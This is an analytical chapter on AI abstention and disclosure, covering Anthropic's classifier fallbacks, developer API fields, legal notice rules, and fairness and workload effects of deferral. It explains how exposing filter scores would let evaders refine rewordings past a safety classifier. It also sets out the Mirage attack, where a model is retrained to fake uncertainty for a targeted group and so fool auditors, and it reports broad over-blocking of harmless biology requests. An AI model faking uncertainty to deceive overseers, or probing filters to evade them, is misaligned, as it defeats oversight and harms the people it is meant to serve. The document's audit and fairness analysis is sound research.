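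## What should be disclosed about an abstention, and can it be checked?

A user needs notice of what happened to her own request (instance-level disclosure), which she could not get even from the third-party tests that Guillaume Verdon asked for. The public needs figures on how the system treats people in general.

### What the person and the public need

A woman whose mammogram an AI system could not read needs to know enough to decide what to do next. A useful letter would tell her that she has no result yet, that the image was unclear, that a radiologist will read it by a certain date, and whom to call if she hears nothing. The broad reason matters because another scan will help if the image was blurred, but not if the clinic's licence forbids a reading for someone her age. If another model or person has already given an answer, she also needs to know which model or person it was, so that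 she can judge how much to rely on it.

The public needs to know the system's coverage, how often it turns away people it should have served, and whether either figure has changed, both overall and by group. Suppose a lender's model abstains on 5% of 10,000 applicants. If 200 of the applicants belong to a small minority and the model abstains on 80 of them, their rate is 40%, while everyone else's is 4.3%. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that abstaining based on confidence disproportionately affects small subgroups. This is likely because the model has seen fewer examples of them. The lender may not have intended this disparity, but nobody could detect it from the overall 5% rate.

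Anthropic discloses some of this for its Claude models. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates a change to the biology classifier to 6 August 2026, which helps a researcher whose results differ between July and September. Anthropic also warns cybersecurity users there to expect high fallback rates. But it gives no figures, and says only that false positives are lowest for biology, distillation and frontier model development. A biologist could reasonably want to know whether "lowest" means one harmless request in a thousand or one in twenty.

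### Details that could help evasion

Some details help a person trying to get round a safeguard more than a person it has blocked by mistake. The table gives my judgment of which person each detail helps more, for a filter against dangerous requests.

| Detail | Use to an honest user | Use to an evader | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the filter acted | Knows to look elsewhere | Learns that this wording failed | The user, at once |
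| Broad category, such as biology | Can contest the block or apply for access | Little, if the policy is public | The user, at once |
| Which model answered | Can discount the answer | Little | The user, at once |
| Whether a message, file or web page set it off | Can remove the cause | Some | The user, in most cases |
| The exact score and cutoff | Learns how close the case was | Learns which rewordings are working | An auditor |
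| The classifier itself | Almost none | Can test rewordings privately, without limit | An auditor |

Disclosing the score is riskier than it seems because it can help people evade the block. Someone who learns only that five wordings failed has little idea what to try next. If the notices also gave scores of 0.96, 0.95, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.66 against a cutoff of 0.5, the evader would see that the third and fifth wordings helped and make more changes like them. Leaving out the score prevents that while still telling honest users about the block.

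The argument applies only when someone has a reason to evade the system. A patient gains nothing by tricking a machine into reading a blurred scan, so a hospital can't use this argument to withhold her uncertainty score from her. A loan applicant might try to game a score, but many ways to raise it, such as paying off a debt, are things the lender should want.

Companies can also make probing harder without hiding anything from the user. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests partly for this reason. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company also considers signs of how trustworthy an account is and lets verified security and life-sciences organisations apply for fewer restrictions. These measures have drawbacks, but they weaken the case for hiding the block.

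### Anthropic's labelled fallbacks

Anthropic's own apps notify the user of a fallback and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The weaker model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation and the user chooses whether to edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

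The notices are less informative about what caused a fallback. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory, attached files and web search results, so Anthropic warns that material the user never typed can trigger one. A student might ask about a river and set off the biology filter because a search result discussed a toxin. If she learns only that the model switched, she may keep rewording her question even though the search result caused the switch.

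The complaints process is also limited. Reporting a mistaken block may help later users, but the help pages contain no commitment to reply or to reconsider the request. People with a legitimate professional purpose can apply to one of the verification programmes, though Opus 5.5 isn't available in the cybersecurity one.

Software developers get more detail. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what the API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, returns when a classifier blocks a request. If no model answers, the software receives an ordinary response marked as a refusal, not an error message, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. If another model answers, several fields record the change of model.

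| Field | What it records | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| `stop_reason` | "refusal", when no model answered | Gives no cause |
| `stop_details` | The category of a refusal and a readable explanation | Both can be empty |
| `model` | The model that produced the answer | Doesn't show why that model answered |
| `fallback` block, inside the answer | The model that declined, the one that took over, and the category | Missing from some later answers |
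| `usage.iterations` | Every attempt, with its model and the amount of text processed | Most users never see it |

The categories are cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general one for other harms. Anthropic states that harmless work can also trigger most of them. When the classifier stops an answer, the fallback block marks where it stopped. If the answer arrives word by word, Fable may have written the text before that mark and Opus the text after it. If the software requested the whole answer at once, Anthropic discards Fable's unfinished part and Opus starts again.

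Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model, so a developer can't look up beforehand which model will take over a blocked request, but can see its name in the response.

### Where the label gets lost

The clearest gap in disclosure comes after the first fallback. For about an hour, the API sends later requests in the conversation straight to the model that took over, provided the developer's software still enables fallbacks. Those answers include no fallback block, because no model declined those requests.

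Suppose a tutoring app shows a notice whenever it finds a fallback block. A student asks about nerve agents for a history essay and sees a notice that Opus answered. She then asks for help structuring the essay. Opus answers again, but this response has no fallback block, so the app shows no notice and she probably assumes that Fable is answering again. The app could have shown a notice this time too if it had checked the `model` field or the list of attempts, since both show that Opus answered.

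Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warned developers about these unmarked answers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, the guide they wrote for Anthropic at the model's launch, and told them to rely on the list of attempts. The documentation still described the same behaviour in late November 2026. Anthropic has closed another gap, however. At launch, if the classifier acted before any words of a streamed answer had appeared, the stream contained no event for the switch. The current version puts a fallback block at the start of the stream and names the second model immediately.

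The signal can also fail to reach users when another company builds on Claude, as seems to have happened at Cursor, which makes a code editor. A user who suspected that Opus was doing some of the work asked on Cursor's forum, *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back?* A staff member replied that the editor had no separate indicator and still showed the request as Fable 5. Users could find the switch only in their usage or billing breakdown. The staff member had logged a request for an indicator and noted that other users had asked too. This was in July 2026, and Cursor may have added an indicator since.

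The reply described the switch as Anthropic's decision, not Cursor's. This seems only half right. Anthropic decides which requests to block, but Bricken and colleagues report that its API switches models only if the customer's software asks for a fallback on that request. They also report that the response then includes the name of the model that answered, so Cursor appears to have had the information it needed to notify users. In the forum thread for Cursor's announcement of the model, *Claude Fable 5*, another user wrote that they would rather stop the chat than be "routed to Opus without knowing".

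The Cursor editor already had a way to notify users when it switched models. In *Selecting Opus 4.8 switches back to Composer 2.5* (2026), a user reports that one mode displayed a message when a usage limit caused a switch. Another mode made the same switch without a message, and the user thought it was a bug.

Inspect, a free testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can catch all of these cases. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that the tool records which model was requested and which one answered, including on the unmarked later turns, and displays a badge beside each affected answer. By default, a refused task typically scores zero, just like a failed one, but testers can set the tool to report refusals as errors. *Fallbacks* also states that a successful fallback leaves the refusal category unreported, whereas Anthropic's current documentation includes the category in the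 fallback block. *Fallbacks* may describe an earlier version of the API, since the launch guide's example also has no category in that block.

With these fields, outsiders could check a company's false-positive rate. They could send the same 1,000 harmless requests every month and count the blocks. If the true rate were 1%, they would usually see about 4 to 16 blocks, so they would easily notice a rise to 3% but would need a much larger test to detect a rise to 1.2%. The company could tune its filter to a published list, so the testers would have to keep some requests private. The measured rate would apply only to the mix of requests they tested.

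### How people respond to an adviser that abstains

A notice also affects how people treat the answers they do get. For *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (October 2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues recruited 600 people online to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or allocating a pension. Each question had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an option, saw a message from an AI adviser, and then kept or changed their choice, without ever learning whether they were right.

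The researchers told one group that the AI would advise on every decision, and the other that it would advise only when its advice was likely to be highly valuable. For the second group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two tasks chosen at random from tasks 3 to 6. On tasks 7 and 8, it advised both groups, always recommending a good option that the participant had not picked. The main outcome measured was how often participants switched to that option.

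The researchers analysed data from 455 participants, 242 of whom had the selective adviser, after excluding people who failed attention, comprehension or bot checks. They classed the 115 who rated their own financial skills highest as experts, though these were not finance professionals.

| | Self-rated experts, selective AI | Self-rated experts, constant AI | Others, selective AI | Others, constant AI |
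|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice, tasks 7 and 8 | 53.3% | 38.2% | 68.1% | 73.4% |
| Good final answer, tasks 3 to 6 | 82% | 85% | 84% | 93% |
| Good final answer, tasks 7 and 8 | 87% | 78% | 85% | 90% |

Among the experts, acceptance was 15 percentage points higher with the selective adviser. Among the others it was 5 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. The gap between the two effects was significant, at about 19 points after adjustment for other factors. On questions where the experts' own first answer was wrong, their acceptance of the constant adviser's advice fell from 57% early on to 41% later, while acceptance of the selective adviser's advice held steady or rose slightly, from 61% to 67%. Abstention therefore seems mainly to have kept confident people from starting to ignore the adviser.

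Wolczynski and colleagues think this is because weighing each piece of advice against one's own opinion takes effort. The experts with the selective adviser did report less mental effort, 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the increase remains unexplained. On two of the middle tasks, the constant adviser also recommended the alternative good option even to people who had already chosen well, which might annoy a confident person. The researchers found no signs that disagreement drove the result, though with only 55 experts in that group they could have missed a modest effect.

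The participants with little confidence did worse overall with the selective adviser. On the tasks where it sometimes withheld advice, 84% of their final answers were good, compared with 93% for those who always had advice. All the advice in this study was correct, so withholding it could only deprive them of help, whereas a real system would withhold its worst advice.

For that reason, I would be careful with the paper's recommendation to give constant advice to people who lack confidence and selective advice to people who have it. If a system abstains because its answer is probably wrong, novices especially should not get that answer, since the paper notes that they are the most likely to follow bad advice. It would be better to give them something else, such as the missing facts they need or the name of a person to ask.

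Participants in the experiment read that the AI would speak only when its advice was "high-confidence, high-value", but the researchers had chosen the silences at random. They needed to do this to separate the effect of silence from the effect of better advice. About 27% of first answers on those tasks were bad, so roughly a quarter of the silences probably came when someone needed correcting. Someone who believed the explanation could easily have taken silence as a sign that her answer was fine, though the study did not measure whether anyone did.

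An explanation of an abstention policy should therefore state what silence does not mean. "No advice available" doesn't do this. "I haven't checked your answer" or "I don't have enough information to compare these two accounts" would be much safer. People should read the policy before they start, because they can't interpret a silence they weren't expecting. They should also see the particular reason for each abstention. Because Wolczynski and colleagues didn't test an unexplained silence or an admission of uncertainty, their study can't show which wording works best. It does show that confident people can become more receptive under a policy whose stated rationale is false, so a company can't cite user satisfaction as evidence that its explanation is true.

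### What the law requires

European law already requires notices in one area where covert withholding is common. A platform "shadow-bans" a user when it makes their posts harder to find without telling them. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to all hosting services since February 2024, requires them to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict content as illegal or against their terms. The duty covers demotion as well as removal. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, whether it used automated means, the legal or contractual ground, and how to challenge the decision. The article exempts deceptive bulk advertising, where a notice would mostly help spammers.

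Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, tested the rule after X restricted his account in October 2023. X's automated systems had apparently misread his post criticizing a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X had breached Article 17 by failing to give him proper reasons. It also found that X had not given him an adequate way to contact the company. In a companion case under data protection law, the court ruled that X owed him information about the automated decision. Other courts need not follow these first-instance rulings, but they show that a vague message sent after someone complains is not enough.

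Article 17 probably does not cover most chatbot refusals. It protects people whose own content a service stores and then restricts, whereas someone who asks Fable about chip design and gets an answer from Opus has had no content restricted. But the Act's reporting rules are a useful model for disclosure to the public. Larger services must regularly publish reports on their moderation, including indicators of how accurate their automated tools are and how often they may be wrong.

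US lenders have worked under a notice rule for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. By the same logic, "our model was uncertain" should not be enough, because it gives the applicant nothing to correct.

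The rule still lets a lender avoid some decisions. If an application is incomplete, the lender can send a notice listing what is missing and setting a reasonable deadline. If the applicant doesn't reply in time, the lender has no further duty to notify her. A lender cannot openly hold a completed application under review forever, but it could use these notices to wear people down with demands for documents, and an applicant who gives up halfway may never get a refusal she could contest.

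In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what explanations of automated decisions must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her finances too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

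The Court also ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The ruling binds national courts across the EU. The same arrangement would suit details that might help someone evade a filter. An auditor could check the cutoff without publishing it.

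It's less clear how far the right applies when a machine abstains. The right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. If the machine passes the file to a human, the lender can argue that no automated decision took place. An earlier ruling by the same court limits that argument where the human relies heavily on an automated score. But a customer whose file is still waiting for review may have no decision to ask about.

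### Faking uncertainty

A dishonest lender could exploit that gap. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants but knows that rejecting them would attract a regulator's attention. Its model labels them "uncertain" instead, and the lender sends them through a review so tedious that many give up. The regulator sees few rejections and a lender that appears cautious.

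To show that this is practical, the researchers built an attack called Mirage. They first train an ordinary model, then retrain it with a different goal for the targeted group. Outside the group, the model still learns to be confident in the right answer. Inside it, the model learns to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, with a slight lean towards the right one. With *C* possible answers and a lean of ε, the target probability for the right answer is

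ε + (1 − ε)/*C*.

With two answers, "will repay" and "won't repay", and ε = 0.2, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. If the lender decides automatically only when confidence is above 0.8, everybody in the group goes to review. But the right answer still has the highest probability, so the model is as accurate as before, and an auditor who checks only accuracy finds nothing wrong. The lender privately keeps a good prediction for each person it claims to be unsure about.

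In a test on credit data, Rabanser and colleagues aimed their attack at people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. This group made up about 2% of applicants. The model's accuracy for them was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it.

The attack leaves a trace because the model is now right far more often than its confidence suggests. An auditor can look for this with a reference set of cases whose outcomes are known. She sorts them into bins by the model's confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share the model got right. The usual summary, called expected calibration error, averages the gaps over all the bins:

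ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share right − average confidence|.

Suppose a model that nobody has manipulated puts 80 cases in the bin around 60% confidence and gets 48 of them right, which is exactly 60%. The lender then moves 20 targeted applicants into the same bin, and the model is right about 19 of them. The bin now has 67 right out of 100, which is 7 points above the stated confidence. If there are 1,000 cases in total, this bin adds only 0.7 points to the overall average error, so it is better to check each bin separately. In the researchers' credit test, the average error rose from 0.9 to 2.9 points, while the gap in the targeted bin was 11 points.

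The auditor has good reasons not to accept figures the lender calculated itself, but checking them directly would require the lender to hand over its model, which it has good reasons to keep private. Confidential Guardian avoids this conflict with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender first commits to its model, which keeps the model hidden but prevents the lender from swapping it later. For each reference case, the lender proves that the confidence score came from the committed model. It then proves that it sorted the cases into the right bins and that every bin's gap is below a limit the auditor has set. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

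Proving that the scores came from the model would not be enough, because the false uncertainty is part of the model. Rabanser and colleagues prove mathematically that an owner can always alter a network of the usual kind so that its confidence changes in one chosen region and nowhere else. The comparison with known outcomes exposes this false uncertainty. The lender must also prove that real applicants' scores come from the same committed model, or it could pass the audit with one model and use another to reject applicants.

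On a laptop, the proof for the credit model took 0.42 seconds per case, so 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. For a much larger network that estimates age from photographs, each case would require an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of data, so 1,000 cases would require nearly four days and over a terabyte. Auditing a large language model would require far more time and data, and the auditor would be checking answers that don't come from a fixed list.

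The audit works only if the reference set includes enough of the targeted people. If the example above had included 4 of them instead of 20, and all 4 predictions were right, 52 of the 84 predictions in the bin would be right. That gap of only 2 points could easily pass the audit. The auditor has to guess which groups a lender might want to avoid and collect cases from each, preferably cases the lender hasn't seen. A failed audit doesn't prove bad faith, since models often become miscalibrated by accident. The researchers treat a failure as a reason to investigate.

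A lender could also pass the audit without faking uncertainty, because a model can be well calibrated even when it has little information. If the lender stops collecting the rent records that would show which young applicants pay reliably, its model may be right about only 60% of them, and the lender can truthfully report 60% confidence. It could also set the confidence cutoff so high that groups with thin records rarely reach it. The cryptographic proof would not detect a problem in either case, because the uncertainty is genuine. A regulator would be more likely to notice one from the lender's abstention rates by group, and could then ask why it had stopped collecting the rent records.

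## Who bears the costs of an abstention?

A regulator can learn from abstention rates by group who has to wait, but not how the wait harms them or who else is affected. When an AI system passes a woman's mammogram to a radiologist, she waits for her result, and if she has cancer, the tumour may grow in the meantime. The radiologist gets a scan that is probably harder than average to read, and the hospital pays for the reading. The radiologist's other patients may also wait longer, although no AI system abstained on their scans. An abstention can also protect people other than the user, as when a chatbot declines to help someone make a poison.

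Chow's rule combines all these effects into the cost of abstaining, *A*, but an error rate leaves them out. The selective risk excludes the woman's case once the system passes her scan on. The hospital could publish an overall error rate that includes the radiologists' mistakes, but a correct diagnosis would count the same whether it took a day or two months.

### A worked example

Suppose a system receives 900 cases from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. It defers 90 of the majority cases and 40 of the minority cases, and each deferral delays the decision by three weeks.

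| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Deferred | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Deferral rate | 10% | 40% | 13% |
| Average delay | 0.3 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 0.39 weeks |
| Wrong answers among cases the system keeps | 81 of 810 | 6 of 60 | 87 of 870 |

The selective risk is 10% for both groups, so an auditor who checked only errors would find nothing wrong. But the minority makes up 10% of the cases and 31% of the deferrals. The waits of 0.3 and 1.2 weeks are averages that include people who don't wait at all. Everyone who is deferred waits three weeks, but a minority member is four times as likely to be deferred.

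The designer could lower the cutoff for the minority until the system defers only 10 of the minority's cases. If the system gets 12 of the extra 30 answers wrong, its error rate on the minority cases it answers rises from 10% to 20% (18 of 90). Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with a three-week wait, and on how well human reviewers would have handled those 30 cases. If the reviewers would have got nearly all of them right, the higher cutoff was giving the minority slower but more accurate decisions. More data about the minority might reduce both the delays and the errors.

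The organisation can also save money at the expense of the people waiting. If the 130 deferrals arrive every month and it pays for enough staff to review only 100, the backlog grows by 30 a month. After six months, 180 people are waiting, and a new arrival waits nearly two months. The delay doesn't change the organisation's selective risk, which is still 10%.

### How abstaining can widen accuracy gaps

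In the worked example, the system was equally accurate for both groups on the cases it kept. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) shows that real systems can be less accurate for one group than for another on these cases. The study used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text on which models were known to rely on misleading clues. In one, the model looks for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed and untreated.

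Abstention would help these patients if the model were unsure about them. But a model that has learned to look for tubes may be confident that a patient without one is healthy. It then misdiagnoses her instead of referring her to a radiologist, while referring other cases in which its mistakes would have been less serious.

As the models abstained more, their average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The results were much less consistent for the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answered everything. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half the examples instead of all of them. The next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the model sorted photographs by hair colour, the worst group's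 accuracy fell. On the other three datasets, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

Jones and colleagues also compared each system with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers at every cutoff, but spread them across the cases without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse for the worst group than the hypothetical ones.

They explain the results using the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A system with cutoff τ gives a right answer when the margin is at least τ and a wrong one when it is at most −τ, and otherwise it abstains. Its accuracy on the cases it answers is therefore

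P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is 1.

| Group's average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy with the cutoff | Share of cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The first group gains most, and the third gets fewer and less accurate answers. Jones and colleagues prove that for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, a higher cutoff raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%.

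As a partial remedy, the researchers trained the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it handled worst. Models trained this way had similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, and abstaining then helped the worst group on every dataset, though small gaps remained on two. But the method requires training data with group labels, which aren't always available. Because the researchers chose datasets with known misleading clues, their study is better evidence of how the gap can widen than of how often it does. They left the cost of abstaining, and the fairness of answering some groups less often, to later research.

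### Which groups get deferred

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* warns that confidence cutoffs affect small subgroups most. The paper sorts people in Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, into subgroups with identical recorded characteristics, and finds that 37% of non-white people are in subgroups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

The authors propose a rule that draws on evidence from broader groups to settle these small ones. It abstains only when the evidence rules out both answers. For example, if exactly half of 100 people with identical records have high incomes, predicting "high" for all of them would be wrong for half, and so would predicting "low". This rule still abstained on 50.4% of the people in Adult. It avoids penalising people for belonging to a small subgroup, but somebody else would have to decide half the cases. (Jeffrey might have told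 the system to report a probability of 50% and leave the decision to its users.)

Not every study finds a large disparity. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how students will do on maths questions, which were set to abstain on 20% of cases overall. The abstention rate was 19–22% for female students, male students and those whose gender was not specified. It rose with age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The authors think this is probably because older students get harder questions. If so, better data about older students might not reduce the gap much.

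A high deferral rate can even benefit a group. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on the task of detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When set to defer 10% of all scans, the systems deferred 38% to 48% of the scans that showed one. A patient with a collapsed lung is probably better off if a radiologist sees her scan promptly than if a machine trained on few such cases decides alone. But in a hospital with a long backlog, she might be worse off than a healthy patient whose scan the machine cleared at once.

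### Showing the prediction with a warning

Some systems only advise a person who makes every decision. In such systems, the designer can hide an uncertain prediction or show it with a warning. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, call the first option selective abstention and the second selective friction. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p* is

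*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The uncertainty score is 1 when the predicted probability *p* is 50% and 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%. With a threshold of 0.88, the system would treat predictions between about 30% and 70% as uncertain. Under selective abstention, a loan officer sees no prediction for these applicants and decides unaided. Under selective friction, she sees the prediction with a yellow flag.

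Sargeant and colleagues argue that hiding predictions creates two tracks, one where loan officers see a prediction and one where they don't. Lenders tend to have fewer or noisier records on groups they have historically turned away, so more people from these groups end up on the track without predictions. Applicants on that track wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get. So two equally creditworthy applicants may go through different procedures because the lender has less data on people like one of them.

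Sargeant and colleagues consider the law in the UK, where the Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. They think an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to qualify, because uncertainty also depends on the quality of the data and how well the model fits. Indirect discrimination is more plausible. It arises when a rule that applies to everybody puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender could cite the legitimate aim of making fewer mistakes on uncertain cases, but it would have to show that hiding the predictions was reasonably necessary when it could have recalibrated the model, set a different threshold for each group, or shown a flag.

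A different threshold for each ethnic group might itself be risky, since the lender would treat applicants differently because of their ethnicity, and the law allows almost no justification for direct discrimination. Showing a flag avoids this problem. It also keeps everyone in the same procedure and gives the officer more information, so Sargeant and colleagues consider it legally preferable to hiding the prediction.

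The paper expresses doubt that flagging a model's prediction for a loan officer leads to better decisions. Its main concern is the case where the model tentatively predicts that an applicant will repay, but the officer sees the flag and refuses the loan. She may know something the model doesn't, or she may be prejudiced. The paper cites research in which most human overrides of an algorithm were no better than chance or favoured people who were already advantaged. An officer may also ignore the flag and follow the prediction. The paper reports no experiment that could settle the question.

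Human involvement can also take away some of the applicant's rights. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows most fully automated decisions in the UK, as long as the person can get information about the decision, make her case, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, and it is not yet clear what counts as meaningful. A lender might therefore have an officer glance at each flagged prediction and argue that the safeguards don't apply. Sargeant and colleagues want reviewers to record why they agreed or disagreed with the model, which would make rubber-stamping easier to spot.

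Public bodies have a further duty to look for such problems before anyone complains. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not require proof that it was. A police force that adopts a tool for predicting reoffending should therefore find out whether the tool's predictions are less certain for women or ethnic minorities, however it displays that uncertainty.

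### The people who receive the hard cases

Organisations often overstate the time that automation saves, because they count the cases their staff no longer see, and machines tend to handle the quick ones. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. The tagged scans made up 56.7% of the total. If radiologists stopped reading them, they would save about 43% of their reading time, and their average time per scan would rise from 51 seconds to 67.

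Some of the difference may come from the tag itself. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* followed 11 radiologists for four months as they read chest X-rays with and without AI results. With the AI results, they read normal images faster, but their reading times for abnormal images did not change significantly.

Automation can also create new work. When the two radiologists who read a mammogram disagree, the scan goes to arbitration for a further review. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a study in which an AI replaced one of the two readers. This halved radiologists' initial readings but quadrupled arbitrations, from roughly 5% of scans to 20%. When the AI used a stricter threshold for flagging scans, arbitrations only about doubled. In some other arrangements they fell. *How much radiologist time can be saved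 by implementing AI* found that halving the readings would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload at Norwegian breast centres, because screening mammograms are quick to read and radiologists have many other duties.

It's harder to find out whether people become less accurate when they see only the hard cases. *Radiologist burnout* argues that reading many normal scans helps radiologists recalibrate and remember what normal anatomy looks like, so taking these scans away could harm radiologists. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* suggests instead that spending most of the day on normal images may make radiologists more likely to miss an abnormal one. Neither passage reports an experiment to test this.

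Pesenti and colleagues ran such an experiment, though with galaxies instead of patients. They asked 226 people recruited online to each classify 150 images that a deferral system had deferred as "smooth" or "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each type, another saw 90% smooth images, and the third saw 90% non-smooth images. The researchers drew images from the same pools for all three groups, so differences in accuracy should come from the mix, not from how hard the images were.

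People did worse on whichever type of galaxy they saw most. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when the types were balanced, 62% when nearly all the images were smooth, and 79% when few were smooth. Average accuracy was 75% with the balanced mix and about 65% with the lopsided ones, though the overall effect of the mix was not significant in the statistical model. The interaction between the mix and the type of galaxy was significant.

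The researchers think that participants expected a more even mix of cases. After many identical answers in a row, people may have begun to doubt themselves and switched when they shouldn't have. In the lopsided groups, a switch was more likely to be wrong after a long run of identical answers. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis, and participants trained on only a few examples and got no feedback. Research on airport and cancer screening has usually found the opposite mistake, where people miss the rare type. A hospital could still easily follow the researchers' suggestion and warn staff that deferred cases may be lopsided.

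Selecting cases for people can also help them. Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people felt more capable and satisfied working on cases a machine had deferred than on randomly selected ones.

When an AI system defers a scan to a radiologist, the patient's risk may also depend on the time of day the radiologist reads it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of women without cancer in early morning sessions but only 71.7% in late morning sessions, so false alarms rose from about 17 to about 28 per 100 of these women. Most deferral systems assume that a human's accuracy stays constant, so they would defer the same scan whether it was 8 a.m. or noon.

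Mou and colleagues designed a system that tracks how often the expert has been right recently and uses this to help decide whether to defer. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate overall than a standard system that ignores time. But the experts were simulated, and the system needs feedback on whether the expert's recent answers were correct, which could take years for a missed cancer. Managers would also have a running record of each radiologist's mistakes, which the radiologists might reasonably resent. Giving a tired radiologist a break may also help more than improving how scans are allocated.

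### Fable 5's biology filters

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Nearly every request about biology, however, went to a weaker model. The overall figure obscured the burden on people asking about biology, much as the 13% deferral rate obscures the burden on one group in the worked example. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

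The main reason was that harmful and beneficial requests in biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier needs careful training to tell such work from an attempt to make a weapon, especially when attackers disguise their requests as ordinary research. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a much better classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. It chose to release the model with a very broad filter and improve the filter later.

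This choice benefited programmers, lawyers and everyone else who didn't need help with biology, as well as Anthropic, which could start selling the model sooner. It mainly disadvantaged biologists. They still had the older model, so they were no worse off than before the launch, but they fell behind people in other fields.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from inside and outside experts, and retrained it. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic didn't publish the number of fallbacks, or how many of the remaining ones involved harmless requests.

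The change mostly helped people with everyday questions, who could now ask Fable to interpret lab results, discuss symptoms or explain biology for a course. Doctors and nurses could also get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable therefore "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". A virologist might see almost no benefit even if the 85% figure is accurate.

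### What the billing rules cover

Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API pay by the token (a fragment of text), so they could in principle pay for a blocked request and again for the fallback. Bricken and colleagues say that, as of launch, Anthropic doesn't charge for the input if the classifier blocks a request before the model produces any output, and it reduces the price of passing the conversation to Opus.

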